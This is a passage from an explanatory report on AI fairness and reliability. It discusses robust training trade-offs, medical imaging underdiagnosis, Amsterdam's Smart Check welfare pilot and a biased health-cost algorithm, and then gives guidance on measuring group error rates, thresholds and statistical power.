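Requiring fairness can also make a model less robust. In *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of requiring equal error rates in a two-class setting like the one with classes A and B. In that example, equalizing the error rates means lowering the cutoff from 1.66 to 1.33, where the model misclassifies 9.1% of each class. The robust cutoff was higher than 1.66, so fairness and robustness require moving the cutoff in opposite directions. Lowering it to 1.33 raises the average error under attack from 25.3% to 28.6%. The error rates also become unequal under attack, at 36.9% for A and 20.2% for B.

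Tran and colleagues proved that, within certain limits, the fair and robust cutoffs always lie on opposite sides of the ordinary one. They found a similar effect in larger networks trained on faces and objects. As they increased the penalty for unequal errors, more examples lay close to the boundary, and the share of predictions that an attack could flip rose by up to 9%. They reduced the damage by capping the loss from any single example, so that badly misclassified examples far from the boundary influenced it less.

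In these experiments, the groups were also the classes the networks had to predict, a weakness shared by the experiments on cats and cars. In the tests on faces, the networks had to guess a person's ethnicity or age, and the fairness penalty compared error rates across those same categories. In Rivas and Frank's income data, the groups were separate from the classes, and the parity constraint made predictions slightly harder to flip. The attack reversed 1.9% of the logistic model's correct predictions with the constraint and 2.4% without it. The constraint lowered accuracy both with and without an attack. A fairness requirement therefore need not make a model easier to attack, although it may when it forces the decision boundary into a region with many examples.

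### Matching the defense to the harm

These results suggest that robust training helps a group when it defends against the disturbance that hurts that group. Pruksachatkun and colleagues came close to testing this by adding pairs such as "he" and "she" to the permitted word swaps, so that the models would also learn to ignore the difference between male and female terms.

On biographies, where the researchers compared only men and women, the extra swaps lowered unfairness from 0.127 to 0.104 with interval bounds and from 0.134 to 0.097 with SAFER. On toxic comments, unfairness rose from 0.184 to 0.237 with interval bounds and from 0.286 to 0.347 with SAFER, though it stayed well below the level with ordinary training. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that it rose because they also measured errors on comments about transgender, non-binary, gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and the added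 pairs included no words for these groups.

The same condition fits the other cases. Training on X-rays worked because the model's reliance on signs of sex caused both its instability and its unequal errors. The attacks on income records changed numbers such as age and working hours, so defending against them prevented the disparity those changes added but did little to reduce the disparity that was already there. Pixel attacks have no particular connection to any group, so training to optimize the average favors whichever examples are easiest to protect.

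Developers can choose a training method by checking which changes to the input cause more errors for one group than for another. Adding silence to recordings multiplied one Whisper model's errors for African accents but barely affected those for Canadian accents, so training that model on recordings with long pauses would probably help speakers with African accents most. Training it to resist tiny changes to the sound wave might not help them at all. None of these methods can correct unfairness in the outcome a model is trained to predict.

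## Medicine and welfare: systems that passed a test and still treated groups unequally

Robust training protects a model against changes its developers anticipated. A hospital or welfare office may also encounter changes that nobody tested for, and some tests compare a system's predictions with the wrong quantity. In either case, a system can do well on a test of accuracy or fairness and still treat groups unequally.

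### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Researchers have built models that match specialists at reading some medical images. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether such models miss disease equally often in every group. They trained models on each of three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. On average, the models ranked a patient with a given condition above a patient without it in about 80% to 86% of pairs.

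The researchers focused on one of the models' answers, "no finding", which means the X-ray shows no disease. A false positive for this answer is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. If a hospital used the model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, that patient would go to the back of the line.

In the largest of the three collections, from a Boston hospital, the model missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. Combining the collections produced the highest average score, but the model still missed disease most often in women and people under 20. The exception was the collection from the US National Institutes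 of Health, where the model missed disease most often in men and people over 80, although the estimate for people over 80 came from only 37 images.

The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, so the model was leaning toward calling them healthy. If their X-rays were just harder to read, both kinds of error should have been more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues regard this as bias against patients who already get worse care. However, young people are less often ill, so part of the gap could come from base rates, as in the earlier example of two groups of defendants. In fact, the model's "healthy" labels were correct more often for women than for men, and more often for young people than for older people.

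The true gaps could also be larger than the measured ones. The test's "correct" answers were diagnoses that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. If a radiologist and the model both miss a woman's illness, the test counts the model's answer as right.

Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* evaluated a model trained on images paired with text. On X-rays from the same Boston collection, the model's rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

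### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Developers can close such gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether the gaps stay closed at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering every combination of:

- four answers (no finding, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart);
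- four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together);
- six training methods;
- twelve settings for each method, with three random starts for each setting.

The methods included ordinary training and group DRO, which focuses training on the group for which the model performs worst. Two others removed information about the patient's group from the model. They train a second network to predict the group from the main model's internal summary of the image, and the main model learns to make the group harder to predict while still making the diagnosis.

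In Boston, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had false negative rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two fairness approaches, Group DRO and removing group information, could close this gap with little loss of accuracy. But for the "no finding" answer, models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, as one would expect given the conflict between fairness criteria.

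The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For each of the 16 combinations of answer and grouping, they calculated the correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere. A correlation of 1 would mean that fairness in Boston perfectly predicted fairness elsewhere. A negative correlation means that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

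| Correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

Fairness carried over inconsistently between datasets. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race. Accuracy carried over much better, with a high correlation in all 16 combinations of condition and patient grouping. A hospital in Spain could therefore use the Boston results to pick an accurate model, but couldn't rely on them to pick a fair one. Outdated thresholds can't explain the inconsistency, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset.

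Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into two parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

In one example, a "no finding" model had almost the same false positive rate for men and women at Stanford. When the model was moved to Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. Equalizing its errors more exactly at Stanford would not have helped, because there was almost no gap there.

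The models that transferred best contained the least information about the patient's group. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, predicted label and patient grouping, choosing the model whose internal summary revealed least about the group led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. One of the two training methods that removed group information had the smallest average gap at other hospitals among the six methods.

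This partly supports the reliability view, because removing a demographic shortcut can make a model both steadier and fairer, as Makar and D'Amour's proof suggests. But developers need to know each patient's group to check for such shortcuts, and measuring average accuracy won't reveal them. Removing group information is also wrong for some diseases, such as breast cancer, where a model should account for sex because it affects the risk.

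### Why equal error rates do not travel

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, explain when fairness should survive a move. Let *X* be the information the model receives, *Y* the patient's true condition and *A* the patient's group. Equalized odds carries over from one hospital to another if

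P(*X* | *Y*, *A*, old hospital) = P(*X* | *Y*, *A*, new hospital)

Patients from the same group with the same condition must have the same distribution of *X* in both hospitals. Because the model's answer depends only on *X*, it will then miss the same share of sick women in the new hospital as in the old one, and the same share of sick men, even if the new hospital has more women or more sick patients. Demographic parity is more fragile. It carries over if each group as a whole has the same distribution of *X* in both hospitals, which is unlikely if a disease is more common in one of them.

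In practice, moving a model to a new setting often breaks both conditions. Schrouff and colleagues trained one model to recognize skin conditions, using photographs taken in two US states, and tested it on patients in Colombia. They trained another on data from a Boston hospital's general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay more than three days, then tested it on data from the same hospital's two cardiac intensive-care units. The table gives the largest difference in accuracy between groups.

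| Model and grouping | Where it was built | Where it was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, by age | 1.05 points | 12.86 points |
| Long stays, by sex | 1 point | 2.7 points |
| Long stays, by age | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| Long stays, by age, after equalizing errors | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The model served patients aged 45 to 64 badly in the general units but well in the cardiac units, so the third row is less stable than it looks. In the last row, the researchers adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age. This nearly removed the gap in the general units but made the gap in the cardiac units larger than it was without the correction. A hospital that tested the corrected model only in its general units would have approved it.

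The researchers tested each part of the data separately to find out what had changed, and for the skin model every part had. The Colombian patients were older (a median age of 44 rather than 40), and the frequency of some conditions differed even among people of the same age and sex. The photographs differed too. For older women with one common kind of benign growth, a typical US case had three and a typical Colombian case had five.

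In the intensive-care data, patients' ages, other illnesses and treatments all differed between units, probably because the units admitted patients for different reasons. The model had no data on the reason for admission. Most methods for guaranteeing fairness in new conditions assume that only one thing changes. Another method keeps only the inputs that behave the same way in both places, but here it would have left the model with no inputs.

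Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used. Their tests can then show what has changed, but they can easily miss a real difference when there are few patients. According to Yang and colleagues, as of 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical AI on patients from outside institutions. Average performance can also drop when a model moves to a new site. A review of radiology systems, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that specificity (one minus the false positive rate) fell by up to 24% at outside sites.

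### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Welfare offices face the same difficulty, and Amsterdam took more care over it than most. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted its own model, Smart Check, to identify welfare applications that needed investigation, while flagging fewer than its caseworkers did and with less bias.

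Amsterdam shared the model and its documents with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. It couldn't legally share applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The two main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which tells the story through the people involved.

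Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases had turned out to be worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the ordinary welfare population. The city also admitted that judging what was worth investigating was partly subjective.

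The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
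| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the second row, on the grounds that every group should carry the same burden of needless investigations. This is not the false positive rate. The two are related by

wrongly flagged share = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

where *p* is the group's base rate. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had brought both groups' shares to 15%, the false positive rates would still have been about 28% and 37%. An applicant who had done nothing wrong would have remained about a third more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch. By the measure in the last row, the same model was biased against Dutch applicants.

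The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its results did not affect the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men.

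The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Suppose past investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 50/60 and each of the 40 a weight of 50/40 makes each group count as having 50 problem cases. The remaining applicants get the opposite weights, 50/40 for non-Western applicants and 50/60 for Western ones, so each group also counts as having 50 cases without problems. The model can no longer learn from the weighted data that non-Western applicants have more problems.

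In testing, reweighting almost removed the difference by nationality, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting also increased the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and the difference between full-time parents and other people in false positive rates. A city spokesperson later said that Amsterdam's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

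A better model can narrow several gaps together, even if it can't close them all. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it calls such side effects mathematically guaranteed if base rates differ.

### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists April to July.

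| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, in testing | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the ones that deserved a closer look.

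Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

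The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still has the text from before the pilot. According to that text, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than a staff member can. Both claims matched the results of the city's tests but not those of the pilot.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The training cases differed greatly from ordinary applications, and a correction designed for the old data may have been too strong for the new. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the excess flags by raising the threshold, but finds the new bias harder to explain. Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 wrong flags rather than 120.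 A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The pilot was therefore stronger evidence that the fairness seen in testing couldn't be relied on than that the model was biased against women in particular.

Stopping the pilot didn't end the unequal treatment, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. The Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, had opposed the experiment from the start. It argued in 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would apply even to an unbiased model.

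### Predicting cost instead of need

More testing in realistic conditions would probably have exposed the problems with Smart Check sooner, but it would not have exposed the flaw in an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. That algorithm did what its makers had trained it to do. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in October 2019, which Mullainathan later compared with his résumé experiment.

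The algorithm helped select patients with complex illnesses for programs that provide dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. The program automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for enrollment and asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients above the 55th percentile. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

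The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and by that standard it was close to fair. At the median score, care that year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker, on average, than white patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

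The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent an average of $1,801 less per year on those who were Black. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get different treatment from them. In one trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

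A simplified formula shows why better prediction could not have solved this. Suppose that

cost = *m* × (number of chronic conditions) − *d*

where *m* is the cost of treating one condition, and *d* is 0 for white patients and $1,801 for Black patients. If two patients have the same cost, the Black patient has *d*/*m* more conditions. With *m* at $3,000, a program that admits everyone who will cost at least $12,000 admits white patients with four conditions and Black patients only if they have about 4.6 or more, on average. Prediction error does not appear in the formula. An algorithm that foresaw every bill to the cent would leave the difference exactly as it was, much as a more precise scale would still read two kilograms heavy for one group.

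Correcting the real algorithm's errors in predicting cost would have helped Black patients slightly by raising their scores. Those in the top 5% of scores cost about 4% more than white patients with similar scores. This 4% gap is small compared with the 26% difference in chronic conditions at the enrollment cutoff.

### Changing the target

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff for automatic enrollment. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would rise to 46.5% without the bias. They got this figure by simulating the replacement of the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The simulation never replaced white patients with sicker white ones, so 46.5% is probably higher than the share in a program based purely on need.

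The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

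The algorithm that best identified high-cost patients selected the fewest Black patients. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, without a fairness constraint or data on patients' race.

Human review did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

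The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a new target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was a reasonable choice. The programs exist partly to save money, insurers record costs accurately, and a review by actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. A company that followed the industry's standard test of accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

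The X-ray models and Smart Check could have the same flaw to some degree, because their targets were past diagnoses and past investigations, which may have been biased.

### Whether these were failures of reliability after all

A defender of the reliability view can reply that none of these systems was reliable or robust in the full sense. NIST's definition of robustness requires a system to maintain its performance, which a model that is fair in one hospital and unfair in the next has not done. The cost algorithm failed the "valid" half of NIST's "valid and reliable". Schrouff and colleagues themselves call the goal "robustly fair" models.

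This usage is reasonable and has practical advantages. Engineers already test systems at new sites and monitor them after launch, and they could check each group's error rates as part of that work. A company might also take unequal errors more seriously as a defect in its product than as an ethical question for another department.

But anyone who gives this reply accepts most of what the other side claims, because the wide definition already includes tests that compare groups. Tests of average performance would have missed much of the problem. When the Stanford model was moved to Boston, its overall false positive rate rose by only two or three points, and evaluators had to separate the results by sex to see that women bore most of the increase. In the health-cost case, even an evaluator who checked whether the scores identified sick patients could have been fairly satisfied with the average.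 Of the three new algorithms, the one trained on cost found 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 14.8% for the one trained on illness. That difference looks like a moderate loss of performance, and it doesn't reveal that its share of Black patients was almost half as large.

Smart Check is a partial exception, because its average results in the pilot were poor enough to alarm the city even without a comparison between groups. But if the city had raised the threshold and improved the average, only the group comparison would have kept the model out of regular use.

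If "performs as required" includes performing equally well for every group, then reliable systems are fair by definition. The claim that they are fair then gives a buyer no new information unless the vendor has tested each group separately and says, as Amsterdam did, which measure had to be equal.

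## What to measure to tell a reliable system from a fair one

A vendor who tests each group separately still has to decide which errors to count, at what setting and on how many people. Any of these choices can make the same system look fair or unfair. Most of the eight steps below use data that a careful developer would collect anyway, but a few need records that companies and public bodies rarely keep.

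### 1. Name the decision and who bears each error

Error rates mean little unless the evaluator knows what happens to a person after each kind of mistake, because the same software can harm different people depending on how it is used.

| Decision | Who bears a false positive | Who bears a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a wanted person seen by a live camera | The passer-by whom police stop | Victims and the public |
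| Find a missing child with the same camera | The child whom police approach by mistake | The missing child |
| Search custody photographs for a suspect | Someone in the collection | The victim of the crime |
| Offer a patient extra care | A sicker patient who loses the place | The patient who goes without |

*Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), written for Essex Police, quotes NPL's view that a false alert from a live camera generally affects a person more than a missed identification does. NPL would therefore worry most about a group with an unusually high false positive rate. But the force's watchlists also include missing people at risk of harm, and for them a miss is the worse error. An evaluator of those cameras should check whether passers-by from different groups face equal false positive rates, and whether missing people from those groups are equally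 likely to be identified (equal opportunity).

### 2. Report both error rates for each group, at the threshold in use

A disaggregated evaluation can mislead if it uses the wrong threshold. When Essex Police bought its cameras, the supplier cited a 2022 NIST test of their Corsight software. The test used a threshold at which photographs of two different white men matched once in 1,000 comparisons. The false match rate was lowest for white women, at 0.05%, and highest for Black women, at 0.11%, among the four groups. The supplier reported the difference as a "bias differential" of 0.0006, the smallest of any algorithm in the test. It did not emphasize that the rate for Black women was 2.2 times the rate for white women.

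Neither figure applies to the cameras in use. The force's watchlists average about 2,000 people. If everyone on the list belonged to the passer-by's own group, the earlier formula for repeated comparisons would give a false alert for roughly 63% of white women and 89% of Black women. No police force could work at the setting that produces those rates, and Essex uses a far stricter one. By February 2026, it had recorded four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces.

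NPL later tested Corsight's software at several thresholds. According to Ashby and colleagues, NPL found no significant difference between groups at 55 (the force's setting), 60 or 65. It did find significant differences at 50 and below, where whether NPL considered the system equitable depended on the size of the watchlist and other settings. A fairness result therefore depends on the threshold and watchlist as well as the algorithm.

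The report should also cover combinations of groups, since the average for Black people in the Cognitec test concealed a large difference between men and women. However, testing more combinations produces more false alarms. If an evaluator makes 78 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about four will look significant even if the system treats everyone equally. Stricter levels reduce false alarms but, as the National Physical Laboratory notes, make real differences easier to miss. A sensible compromise is to name the most important groups before the test and check any surprising results for other groups in a second test.

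### 3. Give the absolute gap, the ratio and the worst-group error

With two groups, the absolute gap and the ratio are easy to read. With 50, as in NIST's tests of face recognition, a reader needs some kind of summary. NIST publishes several, including these:

- *Worst over best* divides the highest group error rate by the lowest.
- *Worst over geometric mean* divides the highest rate by a kind of average. To get the geometric mean of *n* rates, multiply them together and take the *n*th root.
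- The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income, compares every group with every other.

*A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024), a study of voice recognition, gives the Gini coefficient in full. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the error rate of group *i* and *ē* is the average of the rates,

*G* = [*n* / (*n* − 1)] × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |*e*<sub>i</sub> − *e*<sub>j</sub>| / (2*n*²*ē*)

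The first factor corrects for small numbers of groups. The result is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when one group suffers all the errors. The next table lists false match rates per 100,000 comparisons for three hypothetical algorithms in four groups.

| Algorithm | Group rates | Worst-group error | Absolute gap | Worst over best | Worst over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
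| A | 1, 1, 1, 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.64 |
| B | 1, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| C | 10, 10, 10, 80 | 80 | 70 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.64 |

For algorithm A, three pairs of groups differ by 7, and each pair counts twice, so the sum is 42. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 2.75 gives 0.48, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.64.

The ratio of worst-group to best-group error is the same for all three algorithms, even though A makes more errors on one group than on the rest and B makes fewer. The other two summaries distinguish A from B. None of the three summaries distinguishes A from C, which makes ten times as many errors as A on every group, so the worst-group error has to be reported alongside them.

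The ratios also fail when a group has no errors. Dividing the worst rate by the best then means dividing by zero, and so does dividing it by the geometric mean, because a single zero rate makes that mean zero. A rate slightly above zero is also a problem because it can depend on very few people. In NPL's test, a single white volunteer may account for the entire 0.04% rate.

Some researchers merge both kinds of error into one score. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* gives the formula α × (Gini for false matches) + (1 − α) × (Gini for missed matches). Choosing the weight α means judging whose harm matters more, and readers can't see that judgment in the score alone. Publishing both error rates for every group lets readers judge for themselves.

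### 4. Test enough people

A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. For two groups with true error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, an evaluator needs

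*n* = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.0099) / 0.000081 ≈ 1,055

people in each group. Rarer errors demand much larger tests, even when one group's rate is always double the other's.

| True error rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,313 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,481 |

So as a system becomes more reliable, it gets harder to find out whether its remaining errors fall evenly.

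The formula is only approximate when errors are rare. With 1,055 people in each group, the evaluator should expect about one error in the first and eleven in the second, too few for the bell curve behind the formula to fit well. An exact test has about 78% power. The formula also assumes groups of equal size, and the evaluator has to guess the true error rates to use it.

The more serious limitation is that repeated searches for the same person are not independent. Someone whose face resembles a stranger's in one picture will probably resemble that stranger in the next. In NPL's test of the Cognitec algorithm, the 60 Black women accounted for nearly 600 of the searches that should have found nobody, assuming they had as many pictures each as the other volunteers. Those searches were about as informative as 130 independent ones, given their false-positive rate of 9.9% and its standard error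 of 2.6 percentage points (0.099 × 0.901 / 0.026² ≈ 132).

A system that makes no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors among *n* people is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the true rate could plausibly be that high. At a threshold of 0.9, none of the 60 Black women had a false match, but up to about 5% of Black women might get one from a similar set of pictures. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, NPL would have needed to test about 3,000 Black women and find no false matches.

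Medical datasets have the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for models that predict patients' risks, examined 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In the study's simulations, even 8,000 patients per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates. A formula in the same study suggests that detection is much easier in large groups than the simulations indicate, but even by that formula, a test with 308 patients per group could reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more. Detection is difficult partly because a false negative rate is calculated only from people who have the condition, and a group of thousands may include few of them.

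### When "not significant" counts as equitable

The National Physical Laboratory considers a face recognition system equitable if any one of three conditions holds:

- The groups do not differ in performance.
- They differ, but the difference is not statistically significant.
- The difference has no real consequence for people in operational use.

The second condition is easier to meet when the test is small. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and 0% for Black men and white people. NPL judged the variation too small to assess as significant, so the algorithm's false positives at that setting would count as equitable under this condition.

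A test of this size was very unlikely to find a significant difference. If two groups have 60 people each and nobody in one group has an error, an exact test finds a significant difference only when at least six people (10%) in the other group have one. The next table applies the same kind of test to a system whose true error rates are 0.1% for one group and 1% for the other.

| People tested in each group | Chance that the system passes as equitable |
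|---|---|
| 60 | Almost 100% |
| 500 | About 72% |
| 1,055 | About 22% |
| 2,000 | About 2% |

A vendor who wants a pass therefore has a reason to recruit fewer people.

There is still a good case for the rule. Chance produces some difference between any two groups, so a rule that demanded identical results would fail every system, including fair ones. A police force that reacted to every small difference might replace a good algorithm with a worse one. NPL also took steps to avoid missing differences. It tested 401 people because a smaller sample would have reduced the test's power, and it didn't apply the stricter significance levels that many statisticians recommend for multiple comparisons. The test was large enough to detect the gap at 0.8.

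An evaluator can keep these advantages and remove the incentive by requiring evidence that the gap is small. Before the test, the evaluator sets the largest acceptable gap, such as one percentage point. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap (the range of values that fit the data) lies below that limit. Under this rule, the result at 0.85 would not pass, and a smaller test makes a pass less likely. However, a system may never pass for a very small group, however fair it is. In that case, the evaluator should report that the test was inconclusive, not that the groups are equal.

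Some audits make the opposite mistake of comparing a single estimate with a fixed limit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) argues that this ignores sampling error and treats small groups the same as large ones. It proposes a test that covers demographic parity and uses ordinary confidence intervals for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. The Bayesian method starts from a range of possible rates and narrows it as data arrives. For example, if a system flags one person in a group of 30, the raw rate is about 3%. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the 95% range for the group's true rate runs from about 0.8% to 17%, so the raw rate is an imprecise estimate.

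In tests of Corsight's software in Essex, the Cambridge researchers found that, at the force's threshold, the cameras recognized Black participants about 10 percentage points more often than white participants, while NPL found no significant difference. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a study the size of the Cambridge one could easily miss a real gap of ten points. It had 188 actors in total, and the sample-size formula requires about 196 people in each group to detect a difference between 80% and 90%.

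### 5. Retrain or rerun to separate unstable from systematic errors

A gap between groups in a single model may be an accident of its training sample, as Cooper and colleagues found. A developer can check by training perhaps ten versions on different resamples of the data and measuring the gap in each. If one kind of model misses four to six percentage points more women than men in every version, the gap is systematic, and a steadier model would reproduce it. If another kind has gaps ranging from six points against men to nine points against women, the result depends mainly on which version the company sells, and a vote among the versions would probably remove most of the gap.

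The same runs also show which applicants would get a different decision from a different version.

*FairTree* (2026) describes software that searches for subgroups with unusual errors and splits those errors into statistical bias and variance. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 people, one of its tests had more power than a standard alternative under every condition, although the conditions were fairly simple.

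Retraining a model many times does not make up for a small test group. Testing a hundred retrained versions on the same 60 women gives a precise estimate of how the models treat those women, but adds little information about other women.

Buyers usually can't retrain a commercial system, but they can send a language model the same application many times and compare its answers. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input needs a different test, such as comparing its results on several photographs of each person taken on different days.

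### 6. Repeat the group tests under noise, attack and new conditions

For each new condition, the evaluator can calculate how much it adds to the gap between two groups:

added gap = (*B* − *A* in the new condition) − (*B* − *A* in the old one)

where *A* and *B* are the groups' error rates. When Ginjala and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B with background noise, the added gap between Indian and Canadian accents was (11.3 − 3.9) − (7.8 − 4.6) = 4.2 percentage points. If an evaluator tests different people in each condition, each condition needs about twice as many people per group as a test for an ordinary gap of the same size, which makes about four times as many in total. Testing the same people in both conditions usually takes fewer.

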